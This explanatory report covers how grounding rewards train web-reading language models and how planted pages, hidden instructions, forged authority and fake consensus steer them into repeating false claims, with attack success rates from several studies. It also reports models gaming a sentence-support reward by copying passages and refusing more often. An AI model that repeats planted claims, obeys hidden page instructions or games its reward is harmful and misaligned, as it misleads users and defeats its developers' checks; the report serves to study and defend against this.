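# Grounding Rewards and Manipulated Web Content

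## What grounding in web pages means and who can interfere with it

Language models learn from a large body of text and take in nothing new by themselves after training ends. Products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity therefore fetch web pages when a user asks a question and have the model write its answer from them. An answer is grounded, or faithful, when those pages support everything it asserts. Developers value grounding because a model that keeps to its pages makes up less. Many of them train for it with a grounding reward, a training signal that scores an answer higher when the supplied pages support it. But almost anyone can publish web pages, so a perfectly faithful answer can repeat something false.

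In a made-up example, a traveller asks a chatbot for the customer-support number of Larkfield Air, a small airline whose real number is 555-0142. A fraudster has published a page that looks like a directory of airline helplines but lists the fraudster's own number, 555-0199. If the chatbot reads that page and passes the number on, the traveller may end up reading out card details to the fraudster. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported real cases of this kind in *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), with chatbots and search engines directing consumers to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks.

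### How a model answers from pages

The simplest arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a model writes an answer from them. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Software turns the question and every document in the collection into vectors, lists of numbers that capture roughly what each text is about. A component called the retriever picks the handful of documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. The system joins those documents to the question in one long prompt, and the model writes its answer from that. Because the retriever compares texts by similarity of meaning, a false page about Larkfield's helpline can match the traveller's question as well as a true one.

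Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained their model with five or ten passages for each question. One of their tests shows how much the answers depend on the documents. They asked the system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly when it used the 2016 Wikipedia, but only 12% when they switched it to the 2018 edition without retraining. They saw an advantage in this kind of memory being "human-writable", since an editor can update the system by changing a document. They also warned that no outside source is ever likely to be entirely factual.

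Early RAG systems typically searched once, using the user's question as the query (*ITER*, 2026). A search agent is a model that chooses what to search for, what to read and when to answer. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, describes each step as a choice between thinking, calling a search tool and giving the final answer. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to work this way. When the model writes a query between two special markers, the software pauses it, runs the search and adds the results to the text before letting it continue. This repeats until the model answers or reaches its step limit. Two small models trained this way did 41% and 20% better than RAG baselines across seven sets of questions.

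An agent looking for Larkfield's number might search for the airline's contact page, find no number there, and try again with "Larkfield Air helpline". Each extra query is another chance to find the planted page, or a page on the airline's own site that contradicts it. The search results often contain little text. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes each result as a web address, a title, a short snippet and, where available, the text of the page. For about 30% of the ordinary results in its test collection, paywalls and blocks on automated copying left only the snippet.

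### What the model can recall without reading

A model can also answer from its parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from training without reading anything. The term refers to the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code-writing models, identifies it by asking the question with no other text supplied and treating the reply as the model's parametric knowledge. A knowledge conflict arises when a supplied page contradicts that reply, or when two pages contradict each other.

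How models settle such conflicts depends heavily on how the experimenter presents them. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single confident false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, mostly about subjects such as films and books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the model gave its own answer before seeing the false sentence, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. Telling models to use their own knowledge lowered it much further, to between 6% and 71% across five models. The false sentences came with no web address or rival page. A prompt made of one statement and one question also more or less implies that the model should use the statement, so the near-total compliance is best read as an upper end.

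Llama 4 Maverick was also more easily misled about obscure subjects. After committing to an answer, it still accepted the false sentence on 84.6% of questions about them, compared with 53.8% for well-known subjects. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports from earlier work that models rely on memory for well-known facts and defer to the supplied text when they are unsure. A small airline's helpline is very obscure, so a model probably has no memory of it that would contradict the planted page.

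Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cautions that artificial test sets exaggerate how often models reject what they read. Her group found that knowledge conflicts were rare in a collection of claims paired with real retrieved pages.

### Grounded answers and true answers

An answer is factual if what it asserts is true of the world. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) separates grounding from factuality by the source that must support a claim, which is a chosen set of documents for grounding and commonly agreed world knowledge for factuality. Usage varies, and *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) treats both as kinds of factuality, one relative to a given document and the other relative to the world. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving a model a text they know to be wrong.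 In *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023), the text places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so when a model is asked where the tower stands, "Rome" is the grounded answer and "Paris" is the factual one.

The traveller's question can end in any of four ways.

| | The pages support the answer | The pages do not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is true** | The model reads the airline's contact page and gives 555-0142. | The pages list no number; the model recalls 555-0142 from training. |
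| **The answer is false** | The model reads the planted directory and gives 555-0199. | The pages list no number; the model makes up 555-0117. |

Grounding was meant to prevent made-up answers like 555-0117, and a check against the pages catches them. The same check marks down correct answers from memory, which is a real loss. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the system that Lewis and colleagues built still got 11.8% of one set of questions right. The check also passes 555-0199, because the planted page supports it. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) acknowledges that an answer can be both grounded and wrong, and suggests that better source data would reduce such cases. That works for a company's own document store, but nobody can clean the data on the open web.

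Some research on faithfulness assumes that the source text is true. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which offers a scheme for labelling unfaithful sentences in summaries, assumes that the source document and world knowledge do not contradict each other. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) presents a theorem that a faithful response is necessarily factual, which can hold only where the retrieved text is true. The assumption is reasonable when the source is a news article that an annotator has been asked to trust. It does not hold for search results, because a response can be faithful to a planted page and still be false.

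Newer evaluations may score the two properties separately. *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of question-answering agents for businesses, has one score for whether a response contains the expected answer and another, for faithfulness, for whether the evidence available to the model supports the response's claims. It describes the faithfulness score as a rule-based proxy that does not check the meaning of every statement.

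### How training changes what a model does

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scoring rule or another model gives it a number called the reward, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring text more probable. Whatever the scorer measures therefore becomes more frequent, whether or not it is what the developer intended. There is usually also a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so training maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of the drift, where β is a constant the developer picks. Jin and colleagues used an outcome reward, which scores only whether the final answer matches a reference answer. They also left the retrieved text out of the weight adjustment, so that the model learned from its own queries and reasoning and did not learn to write web pages.

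Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same question, one of them marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs directly, without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers during training. Their method, DPO, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model. Write m for the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to an answer. For each pair, training then minimises

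−log σ( β × [ m(preferred) − m(rejected) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer gains ground on the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round get the most weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without that weighting. The mathematics is indifferent to why somebody preferred one answer. If the labeller preferred the answer that stuck to the page, the model moves towards sticking to pages.

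Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Older methods train a second model to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO compares the model's answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, 64 in the original work, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the first two answers more probable and the others less. With rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the model learns nothing from the question.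 Because advantages are relative, training can make a bad answer more probable if it scores above its group's average.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model describes what an attacker can access and do. The attacker who matters for web-reading models can publish pages and edit pages that are open to the public, such as wiki articles and forum threads. The attacker cannot change the model or the search engine's ranking code, and cannot see or change the model's instructions. The user is honest and not involved in the attack. Source poisoning means publishing or editing pages so that a model repeats a chosen claim. An attacker with the same access can also hide instructions to the model in a page, which is a different technique.

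Researchers make slightly different assumptions about what an attacker can control. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) assume the attacker can add a few texts to the collection that the system searches, for example by maliciously editing Wikipedia. They cite a conservative estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia articles are open to such edits. Chen and colleagues rule out Wikipedia, government sites and university sites, so the attacker controls only their own pages. The Larkfield fraudster fits this stricter assumption, needing only a domain name and a plausible page that ranks in search results.

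The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked questions on which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. Zou and colleagues break success into two conditions. The retriever has to pick the planted text for the question, and the text has to lead the model to the false answer once it is in the prompt. If the model would never give that answer otherwise, then

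ASR = (chance that the page is retrieved) × (chance that the model repeats the claim, given that it is).

The two can conflict. For example, a page that only repeated the user's question would match it perfectly but would not move the model toward any particular answer.

Published attack success rates (ASRs) count different things. Suppose 100 travellers ask for Larkfield's number in their own words. The planted page turns up for 30 of them, and the model repeats the false number to 24 of those 30. Under Zou and colleagues' definition, the ASR is 24%. Chen and colleagues assume that the page has already reached the search results, so their set-up would give 24 out of 30, or 80%. Arzanipour and colleagues count a poisoning attack as successful once the retriever has picked the page, whatever the model then writes, so they would count 30 successes.

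A model that repeats nearly everything it reads can therefore still have a low overall rate if its search engine seldom returns the planted page. Training for grounding mainly changes how likely the model is to repeat what it reads. In a search agent, it may also change which queries the model writes, and so which pages it reads.

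## How rewards for grounding are built

To reward grounding, developers need a way to decide whether a page supports an answer. In 2021 and 2022 they paid people to judge this. Later designs instead use passages whose contents the developers control, or a second model that compares each claim with the pages.

### Raters who compared answers and quotations

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model issued commands to search Bing, follow links and quote passages, then wrote an answer from its quotations. Contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each answer's references were, marked how well those references supported each claim, and chose the more useful answer overall. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. The contractors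 did not have to research whether claims were true, a task Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective.

Training used only the last of these judgements, the rater's overall choice between answers. These choices were used to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater will prefer and whose score serves as the reward. The trustworthiness ratings therefore mattered only as far as they influenced the overall choice. Nakano and colleagues tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings too, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. They warned that the procedure gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. They also pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms, which their browser did not allow, could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would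 probably strengthen this behaviour if the model ever happened to try it.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes a similar system called GopherCite. It passed the user's question to Google Search and wrote a short answer with one quotation, which the software forced to match the page word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. Under their instructions, the evidence had to convince them that the whole answer was true, and they had to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false. This second rule catches only errors that the rater can already recognize. Few raters would know the helpline number of a small airline, so 555-0199 with a matching line from the planted directory would probably pass.

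Menick and colleagues found that an answer could be supported by its quoted evidence and still be false. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that mentioned the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported, although their comments suggest they could see the claims were false.

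Better instructions might fix some of this, but Menick and colleagues identified a deeper cause in the format, which requires a quotation for every answer. The true answer may have nothing to quote, since it is hard to find a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. GopherCite correctly answered a question about how much of the brain people use because there are articles debunking the 10% myth. The same problem helps the Larkfield fraudster, since probably nobody has published a page saying that 555-0199 is not the airline's number. Menick and colleagues did not try to filter out untrustworthy sources. They considered a fixed list of trusted sites unworkable because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim.

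WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, where 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues believe that Bing's filtering and their own instructions to prefer reliable sources helped. WebGPT still sometimes quoted very poor sources, and once told the user that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

### Training on passages that are false on purpose

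Human ratings are slow and expensive. When a page and the model's memory agree, raters also can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used. A counterfactual passage, which someone has deliberately edited to state something false, makes the two disagree, so the answer shows which one the model relied on, as in the Eiffel Tower example.

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, turned this into a training method. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and chose subjects from popular Wikipedia pages so that models would remember them well. GPT-4 wrote a passage stating each fact. The researchers replaced the object, including its aliases and grammatical forms, with another of the same type, so that the passage consistently stated the false version. For each question they wrote two answers with short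 chains of reasoning, a "faithful" one that follows the edited passage and a "stubborn" one that follows the real facts.

One of their examples concerns the English footballer Bobby Moore. The question asks who is head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. In reality Moore was British, and the British head of state is Charles III. The edited passage describes Moore as American and says that President Željko Komšić, who is really a Bosnian politician, leads the United States. The faithful answer is therefore Komšić and the stubborn one is Charles III. Bi and colleagues label Komšić as preferred and Charles III as rejected, then train with the ordinary DPO loss:

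−log σ( β × [ m(Komšić) − m(Charles III) ] ).

As before, m is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability when training began. At the start, m is zero for both answers, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the Komšić answer and halves that of the Charles III answer. Their m values become +0.693 and −0.693, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.626. If the two changes were reversed, the loss would rise to about 0.765. Because training reduces the loss, it makes the true answer, Charles III, less probable whenever this passage is in the prompt.

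The method has a reasonable purpose, since models that rely on outdated memories are a real problem for anyone who uses retrieval. Bi and colleagues recommend this kind of training as standard practice. But every pair prefers the false answer. The model's input consists of the passage and the question, so the pairs include no example of a false passage that should be rejected.

Such data now take little time and computing power to make. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) produced 99,094 counterfactual examples from two existing question sets in about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer. Their software finds the name that answers a question and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type. In one example, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette. In another, replacing Chicago with Amritsar produced a baseball team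 called the Amritsar White Sox. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that some results are implausible, but the dataset still labels the substituted name as the faithful answer. A model trained on those labels would therefore learn to follow passages that a careful reader would doubt.

CANOE, a method by Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, uses false passages for only part of its training. GPT-4o generated the questions and passages from Wikidata facts, giving 10,000 question-answer pairs across four tasks:

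- A straightforward passage states the answer plainly.
- A reasoning passage requires the model to connect two to four facts.
- An "inconsistent" context mixes passages from up to three different questions in random order, so that the model must find the relevant one.
- A counterfactual passage states something false.

The model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. The total reward is the sum of three rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The accuracy reward is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the expected one. To test the long answer, the software replaces the original passage with it and asks the model the question again. The proxy reward is 1 if the model then gives the expected short answer. The format reward is 1 if the response has the required layout.

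Si and colleagues illustrate the layout with a question about which country Super Mario comes from. If the passage instead said Brazil, a well-formatted response that said "Brazil" in both answers would earn 3 points. One that said "Japan" would earn only the format point, because its long answer would also lead the model back to Japan. If three responses in a group of four said Brazil and one said Japan, GRPO would give each Brazil response an advantage of about +0.58 and the Japan response, which is true, an advantage of about −1.73.

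Si and colleagues added the proxy reward because models trained with ordinary GRPO on short answers alone began copying fragments of the passage, even when the task called for full sentences. They also found that replacing the counterfactual items with true ones lowered CANOE's average scores, which gives developers a practical reason to keep false passages in the training data.

### Citations, refusals and chains of evidence

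Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, train on documents retrieved from the web and add no deliberate falsehoods. Their method, Ground-GRPO, rewards correct answers, correct citations and abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence is missing or not good enough. It first trains the model on questions that the documents can answer. For each statement in the response,

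- the answer reward is 0.5 if the statement contains a reference answer, and 0 otherwise;
- the citation reward is +0.5 if a statement containing a reference answer cites documents that support it, and −0.5 if its citation is wrong.

A language-inference model, which judges whether one text implies another, checks the citations. Correct formatting earns 2 points, and one correct and correctly cited statement adds 1, for a total of 3. If the citation is bad, a well-formatted response earns only 2 points, the same as one with a wrong answer.

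The second stage adds questions that the documents cannot answer. Software scores how closely a response resembles a standard apology for finding nothing in the search results, from 0 to 1, and treats any score above 0.85 as a refusal. When the documents lack the answer, refusing earns up to 1 extra point and answering earns nothing extra. When they contain it, attempting an answer earns an extra 0.5. A model that correctly recalled the number 555-0142 when no page listed it would score lower than one that declined to answer. The refusal reward does not depend on who published the documents.

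Search agents need a different scheme because answering their questions often takes several steps and they choose which pages to read. Zhang, Lv and colleagues designed citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR) for this setting in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026). A language model first breaks each training question into simple statements called rubrics, with blanks for the names the agent must find. For example, the question might be "Which city is home to the university where the founder of Larkfield Air studied?" The model would break it into three rubrics: a person founded Larkfield Air, that person studied at a university, and that university is in a city.

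After the agent answers, a judge model makes three checks on each rubric. The agent's response must name everything in the blanks. The pages that the agent cited must fully support the completed statement. And the statement must link to the final answer, either directly or through other supported statements, so that the agent cannot score with unrelated facts. The rubric reward is

r = (rubrics that pass all three checks) ÷ (all rubrics).

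An agent that named the university and the city but never the founder would pass only the last rubric and score one third. Zhang and colleagues do not require the intermediate names to match the reference names, so an agent could still pass the rubric about the founder if a page it cited named the wrong one.

The training method then combines r with an outcome reward O, which is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise:

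R = (1 − α) × O + α × O × (r ÷ the highest r in the group).

With α at 0.3, the value that worked best, a correct answer with a complete chain earns 1. A correct answer with a third of the chain earns 0.8 if the best answer in its group has a complete chain. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations. When Zhang and colleagues gave rubric rewards to wrong answers as well, their smaller model's score on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. If few answers in a group are correct, a wrong answer with good citations can score above the group's average, and training then makes it more probable. This is direct evidence that rewarding good citations without checking the answer can teach a model to give wrong answers, even without planted pages.

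### Counting supported sentences

For long answers, the most direct reward is the share of sentences that the pages support. A checking model reads the retrieved passages and estimates the probability that they support each sentence. If an answer has n sentences and the checker's cut-off is κ, the reward is

R = (number of sentences with an estimated probability of at least κ) ÷ n.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that a model can raise this reward by copying. A sentence lifted from a passage is almost certain to have that passage's support, whereas a sentence in the model's own words may contain a mistake. Let ρ be the share of copied sentences, and let c and a be the rates at which copied sentences and the model's own sentences have support. Then

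R = a + ρ × (c − a).

Since c is larger than a, copying more raises the reward even if the model's own writing becomes no more reliable. In one collection of answers, human labellers found that 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others lacked support. At those rates, an answer scores about 0.92 if 40% of its sentences are copied and about 0.96 if 80% are.

Models learn this shortcut quickly. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to maximise the reward and tested it on questions that require long answers. They also tried two common defences: a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a penalty for copying.

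| Training | Sentences with support | Words copied | Average length | Refusals | Exact matches with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

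Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum while the answers became short, mostly copied and less often correct. The drift penalty held copying steady, but refusals more than doubled. With the copy penalty, the model declined most questions. It also wrote more sentences that added no information beyond the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The checker accepts such sentences because they contain hardly anything to contradict.

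Ordinary GRPO contributes to the problem by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so a copied or empty sentence is rewarded when the whole answer scores well. Pham and colleagues instead score each sentence separately, giving it credit only if the model did not copy it, the question alone does not already imply it, and the passages support it. Their method then compares each sentence with every other sentence written for the same question. Across four models and five question sets, the typical result was a 38% lower error rate in the models' own sentences and 46% more supported ones.

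Their correction discourages lazy copying but doesn't address false claims. Pham and colleagues write that "a copied sentence inherits its source's reliability". The same is true of a paraphrase, and a reworded sentence giving the false number 555-0199 would still earn full credit.

### How outcome rewards differ

An outcome reward, like the one Jin and colleagues used for Search-R1, scores only the final answer, so it trains a model to rely on retrieved pages only to the extent that they help it answer correctly. Suppose the pages in training are right for 90% of questions and the model's memory is right for 50%. A model that always repeats the pages averages a reward of 0.9, while one that always answers from memory averages 0.5, so training favours the pages. Repeating the page earns nothing on the remaining 10% of questions, which gives the model some incentive to notice bad pages, though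 a weak one if they are rare or look just like good ones.

The two kinds of reward can use the same formula. CANOE's accuracy reward and Search-R1's outcome reward both check whether a short answer matches a reference, but the references come from different sources. For CANOE's counterfactual items, the reference comes from the false passage, so the reward measures agreement with the passage. With a true reference, the same formula would reward the true answers, "Charles III" and "Japan".

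Outcome rewards score a lucky answer as highly as a well-researched one. Zhang and colleagues observed that agents trained on outcomes alone drifted towards shortcuts, often settling on an answer from the last few conditions in a question without checking the others. On questions that all their larger agents could finish, the outcome-only agent cited an average of 3.5 pages, compared with 4.3 for the agent trained with CaRR. Checking more pages could also help an agent notice that one of them is wrong.

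Combining the two kinds of reward is one response. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, a project at Ant Group, measure grounding by how much an answer depends on its evidence. They compute the answer's probability with all the documents in the prompt, and again after removing the supporting document that matters most. The evidential contribution is

E = log P(answer, all documents) − log P(answer, key document removed).

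If removing the document cuts the probability from 0.6 to 0.03, E is log 20, or about 3. Values below a threshold count as zero, and the software divides the rest by the square root of the answer's length so that long answers gain no advantage. Tan and colleagues recognised that this could reward "faithfully wrong" answers, which accurately repeat an erroneous document. They therefore rescale the score to between 0 and 1 and multiply it by a correctness reward, so that a wrong answer earns zero, whereas adding the two would give a faithful but wrong answer partial credit.

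Multiplying the grounding reward by correctness removes the incentive to repeat a false page during training, when a reference answer is available. This can teach a model to recognise false pages only if the training data contain some.

| Method | What earns a high reward | Are there false passages in the training data? | Does any term test whether the page is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Raters prefer the answer and its references | None added on purpose; pages come from the live web | Only through the rater's view of the source |
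| GopherCite | Raters prefer the answer, which should be plausible and supported | None added on purpose; pages come from Google Search | Only if the rater knows that the answer is false |
| Context-DPO | The answer follows the passage | Yes, in every pair | No; the true answer is the rejected one |
| CANOE | Short and long answers agree with the passage | Yes, in one of four tasks | No |
| Ground-GRPO | The answer matches a reference and has correct citations, or the model declines when documents lack the answer | None added on purpose; documents come from the web | No, but the answer must match a reference |
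| CaRR with outcome reward | The final answer is correct and cited pages support each step | None added on purpose; pages come from the live web | No, but the final answer must match a reference |
| Share of supported sentences | Passages support a large share of the sentences | None added on purpose | No |
| CTRL-RAG (combined reward) | The answer is correct and depends on a supporting document | None added on purpose | No, but the answer must match a reference |
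| Outcome reward (Search-R1) | The final answer matches a reference | None added on purpose | No, but the answer must match a reference |

The table covers the main designs for scoring how well a claim is supported. Other rewards use outside evidence that a claim is true or take the page's source into account.

### What is known about commercial models

Companies have been involved in this research from the start. OpenAI built WebGPT and DeepMind built GopherCite. Microsoft researchers helped to develop Context-DPO, Zhipu AI helped to develop CaRR, and CTRL-RAG comes from Ant Group. Some commercial models have therefore probably been trained in this general way.

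The published experiments used research prototypes and open models, mainly from the Llama and Qwen families, so they do not establish which rewards shaped the current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity. For those products, the details that matter most for manipulation are not public: how much grounding counts relative to correctness, whether the training data include counterfactual passages, and whether raters or checking models are shown who published a page. An outsider can measure how readily a commercial model repeats false claims from a page, but cannot tell from that alone how much of the behaviour came from a grounding reward.

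## The ways a web page can manipulate an answer

A fraudster who wants travellers to call 555-0199 could hide an instruction to the chatbot in a page's code, state the false number as a fact, make the page look official, or rely on a true statement about somebody else's number. A grounding reward affects some of these methods more directly than others.

### Four kinds of manipulation

| Kind | How it could work for Larkfield Air | Would a check against the pages pass "555-0199"? |
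|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page | Text that human readers cannot see orders the model to give 555-0199 | Only if the page also presents the number as a fact |
| False evidence | A directory lists 555-0199 as the airline's helpline | Yes |
| False signs of authority or agreement | The directory imitates a regulator's site, or three seemingly unrelated sites list the number | Yes |
| True evidence that answers a different question | A page correctly lists 555-0199 for Larkfield Air Tours, an unrelated agency | It should not, but a careless check would |

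Hidden instructions are a form of indirect prompt injection, in which instructions to the model are placed inside content it reads on a user's behalf. A model that obeys them wrongly treats that content as a command. Grounding rewards do not measure whether a model makes this error, so they affect it indirectly at most. Training a model to base its answers on web pages might also make it more likely to obey instructions in them, but a check for supporting evidence does not reward obedience alone.

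The simplest form of manipulation is false evidence, such as the planted directory. False signs of authority or agreement make a false claim more believable. These include an official-looking name, fabricated credentials, or several pages that seem to have reached the same conclusion independently. Most grounding rewards give the same credit no matter who published a page, so they give the model no reason to examine these signs.

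When a page gives true evidence for a different question, the effect depends on the checker. The page about Larkfield Air Tours does not support 555-0199 as the airline's number, so a strict checker would lower the score and training would discourage the mistake. A checker that only looked for the number somewhere in the page would reward the mistake.

Hidden content can include false evidence as easily as instructions. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that websites can often recognise the software that fetches pages for an agent. An attacker can then serve the planted text only to agents, and a person who checks the citations will see a page without it.

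### Where the research began

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page the user had open in the Edge browser. The chatbot followed instructions on that page even when the user could not see them. Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval blurs the distinction between data and instructions, because the model receives both as text. The dangers they listed included data theft, fraud, malware and manipulated answers. They found that a model influenced by a planted instruction might run further searches for evidence to support it, and so produce an answer with citations.

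The following year, Zou and colleagues began a second line of research with PoisonedRAG, which used false statements instead of instructions. Each planted text had one part to match the question and another to produce the false answer. With five planted texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million texts, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a standard question set.

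Later work showed that this figure depends heavily on how many correct passages compete with the planted ones. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured 62% for the same method on the same question set. After they added more passages containing the correct answers, the ASR fell to 11%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, it fell from 81% to 20%. The correct passages displaced many of the planted ones from the retriever's selection and contradicted those that remained. A method that dismisses the correct answer as outdated remained more effective, falling from 88% to 50% on Natural Questions. A small airline's helpline has few correct pages to compete with a false one, so the original, higher figures are probably the better guide there.

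Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, turned the claim that an answer is outdated into a full story. Their document presents the correct answer as once accepted, describes invented events that overturned it, and cites supposed authorities for the new answer. One document per question produced attack success rates between 61% and 91%. But their version of Natural Questions had fewer than 130 genuine passages to search, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The experiment therefore shows that small models often give the false answer when shown such a story, but it provides little evidence about whether a search of the open web would find the document.

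In tests by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, planted instructions worked better than false evidence. When the attacker knew how the retriever worked, the instructions succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 64% for false evidence. In a 2026 test of newer models, false evidence worked better.

### How often search agents accept planted results

*SafeSearch*, a benchmark with 300 test cases, had already covered both misinformation and prompt injection. Chen and colleagues built their own test, SearchGEO, to compare the mechanisms. They gave 13 models the same 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each inviting the model to recommend a product or service. Each model answered every question seven times, once with ordinary search results and once under each of six attacks, making 308 cases per model. The ASRs cover the 264 attacked cases. Software replaced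 the top search result with a planted one, or the top three for the last two attacks, and a judge model decided whether the answer recommended the attacker's choice. The six attacks, with their average ASRs, were:

- Hidden instructions (0.3%) address the agent from parts of the page's code that readers do not see.
- Hidden evidence (2.4%) puts a factual-sounding claim in the same places.
- A misleading snippet (1.2%) makes the claim in the search-result summary while the page itself stays neutral.
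- Forged authority (14.2%) uses one page that poses as an institution's.
- Synthetic consensus (24.8%) uses several kinds of page, such as news and forum posts, that support the claim without citing one another.
- An authority-and-citation chain (37.2%) uses an institutional page, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both.

Chen and colleagues count the two hidden versions as a single mode, which is why they describe five modes. The models differed widely:

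| Model | All six attacks | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
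| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The overall rates make most models look safer than they are, because three of the six attacks hardly ever worked and an attacker would choose one of the other three.

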